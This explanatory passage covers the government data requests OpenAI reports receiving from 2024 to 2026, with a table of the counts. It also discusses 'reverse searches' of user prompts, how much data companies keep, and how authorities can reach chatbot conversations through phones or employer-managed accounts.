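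OpenAI publishes the number of data requests it receives worldwide. Non-content requests cover details such as a name, email address or payment record, while content requests cover what a user typed or uploaded and ChatGPT's replies. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with the latest totals from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
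|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total grew elevenfold in a year and a half, while the number of ChatGPT users roughly tripled. Police and other authorities seem to have learned that chatbot records can be useful.

These figures aren't broken down by country, so they don't show whether UAE authorities made any requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts in response to the requests in the table. Even if all of them belonged to young adults in the UAE, that would be about one in 6,000 of the country's young weekly users at the time. The table leaves out US national security requests because American law allows OpenAI to report them only in broad ranges.

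The number of requests could also become a poor guide to how many people they affect, because authorities can ask a company to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) calls this a "reverse search". A search for a distinctive prompt may lead to one person, but a search for everyone who asked about a banned political group could expose thousands. In one American child-safety case, a suspect had shared his ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer, and the government used them to try to identify him. Abdalla considers that request appropriate, but warns that others could misuse the method without safeguards.

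How much user data a government can obtain depends partly on how much OpenAI keeps. Abdalla reports that AI companies may hold users' prompts, conversation histories and inferences about the users. Tools connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages and passwords. A company can't hand over data it has deleted or never collected, but keeping less may make its assistant less personalized and misuse harder to investigate.

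Authorities can sometimes get a user's conversations without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI's reports wouldn't include requests made to anyone else. Police who can unlock a suspect's phone can read the conversations in the app. An employer or university may be able to export conversations from the accounts it manages, so an official could ask it instead of OpenAI. A foreign worker whose residence depends on his job may face more risk if he complains about his boss on a company account than on a personal one.
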